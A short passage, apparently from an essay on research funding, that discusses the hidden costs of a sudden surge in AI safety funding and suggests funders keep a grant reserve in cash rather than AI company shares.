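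This calculation leaves out the harm a surge might do by taking up the time of people already in the field with hiring and supervision. It also excludes spending that doesn't require many new staff, such as spending on computing power.

Donors can reduce the damage from a surge without slowing it. Freeman and Van Reenen propose adding a little extra to each grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. AI safety funders could hold a similar reserve in cash instead of AI company shares, so it would keep its value if those shares fell.
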